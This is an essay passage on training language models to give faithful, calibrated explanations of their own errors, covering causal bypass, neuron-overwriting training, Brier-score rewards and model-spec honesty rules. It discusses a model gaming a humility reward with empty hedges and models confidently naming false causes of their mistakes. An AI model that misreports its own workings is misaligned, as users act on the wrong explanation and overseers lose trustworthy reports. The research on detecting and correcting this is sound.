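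Training can also produce causal bypass, in which true reports don't depend on the state they describe. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes how training a model to seek risks may also teach it that it is risk-seeking. The model might then keep saying so even if it stopped seeking risks.

Tang and colleagues, who found this problem in models trained to report a neuron's activity, largely fixed it by intervening during training. They overwrote the neuron's value at random and trained the model to report the new value:

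loss = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on overwritten values) + β × (drift from the original model)

The weight w balances the two kinds of report, and β limits how much the rest of the model's behaviour changes. The overwritten values covered ten times the neuron's natural range, so the model couldn't easily ignore them. Reports then matched the overwritten values much better, and reports on natural values also improved, especially for unfamiliar kinds of text. Tang and colleagues require a model to succeed on both natural and overwritten values, because it could succeed on the overwritten ones just by detecting anomalies.

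A developer could apply this to structural errors by putting some same-text pairs in the training set and keeping others for the test. However, the skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers that were missing from the training data, so each component might need its own examples. Signals in late layers also remained hard to report, perhaps because too few layers come after them to carry the information into the answer. This is a problem for letter counting, where late layers seem to cause many of the errors.

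Training also changes the model, so labels measured beforehand may no longer be true. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this does less damage than one might expect. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if a cue were removed, using labels from the original model and penalizing changes in behaviour. When training had changed the correct explanation, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, explanations matched the original model better than the trained one.

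Some structural faults may also survive retraining. Ait Hou and colleagues report that a version of Qwen2.5-32B retrained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had almost the same gap between even and odd lists as the original (0.39 and 0.40). Old labels may therefore be good enough for training, but the developer still has to repeat the interventions on the trained model before scoring its explanations.

Finally, a developer might reward answers for sounding humble. A model trained this way could reply to every question that it can't observe its own workings and may be mistaken. That is hard to fault and tells the user nothing about the error. It is better to have the model give a probability for each cause and to penalize it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the cause was present, 0 if not). If a cause is present in a share q of such cases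 and the model states p, then

expected penalty = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p = q. For a cause present 80% of the time, stating 80% costs 0.16 on average, a cautious 50% costs 0.25, and certainty costs 0.20. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* used a reward of this kind when training the observer to predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour.

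### What the model should say

A good answer states what went wrong, the likely cause, how the model knows, and how to check it. For the strawberry error, it might read: "I said two, but there are three r's. The most likely cause, at about 70%, is that I received the word as a few tokens, not as letters. I'm inferring this from what is known about language models, not from any record of how I counted. If I still say two when you spell the word out, the cause is probably something else." If the cause of an error is unknown, the answer should say so.

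The developer has to decide how the model may describe the basis for its explanations. The model should call an explanation an inference unless it has passed the test with same-text pairs for that particular cause. The developer can run the proposed check and automatically score the model's prediction against the result.

Developers' published rules already support this approach. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) introduces the current version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, organized around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes one of them, honesty and transparency, as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should be calibrated and transparent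 about its own confidence and reasoning. An answer such as "I lost count halfway through the word" meets neither standard if the model has no evidence that this happened.

However, rules of this kind can't supply the missing evidence. A model can be sincere, in whatever sense that applies to it, and still name the wrong cause of its error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Explaining its own error is one of those cases, and good examples have to come from errors whose causes someone has measured.

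### When general knowledge is enough

For most users, a correct general-knowledge answer is probably good enough. Someone who wants the r's counted needs to know that spelling the word out or running code will help, and a true remark about tokens conveys that regardless of where the model got it. In the invented example, another model could provide nearly all the benefit. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly want researchers to judge self-explanations by whether they help people decide and act, and suggest treating them as arguments for a person to evaluate. But they don't think usefulness can replace faithfulness, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

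A general explanation fails when an error has an unusual cause. If a model says it overlooked a clause in a contract, the user will ask it to look again. But if an extractor removed the clause before the model received the contract, looking again can't help, and the model may invent a clause. The user is also unlikely to notice that the explanation is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were incorrect.

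General knowledge is less useful to developers than to users. A model that always gives the most common cause can't help developers find errors with other causes, so they still have to run the interventions.
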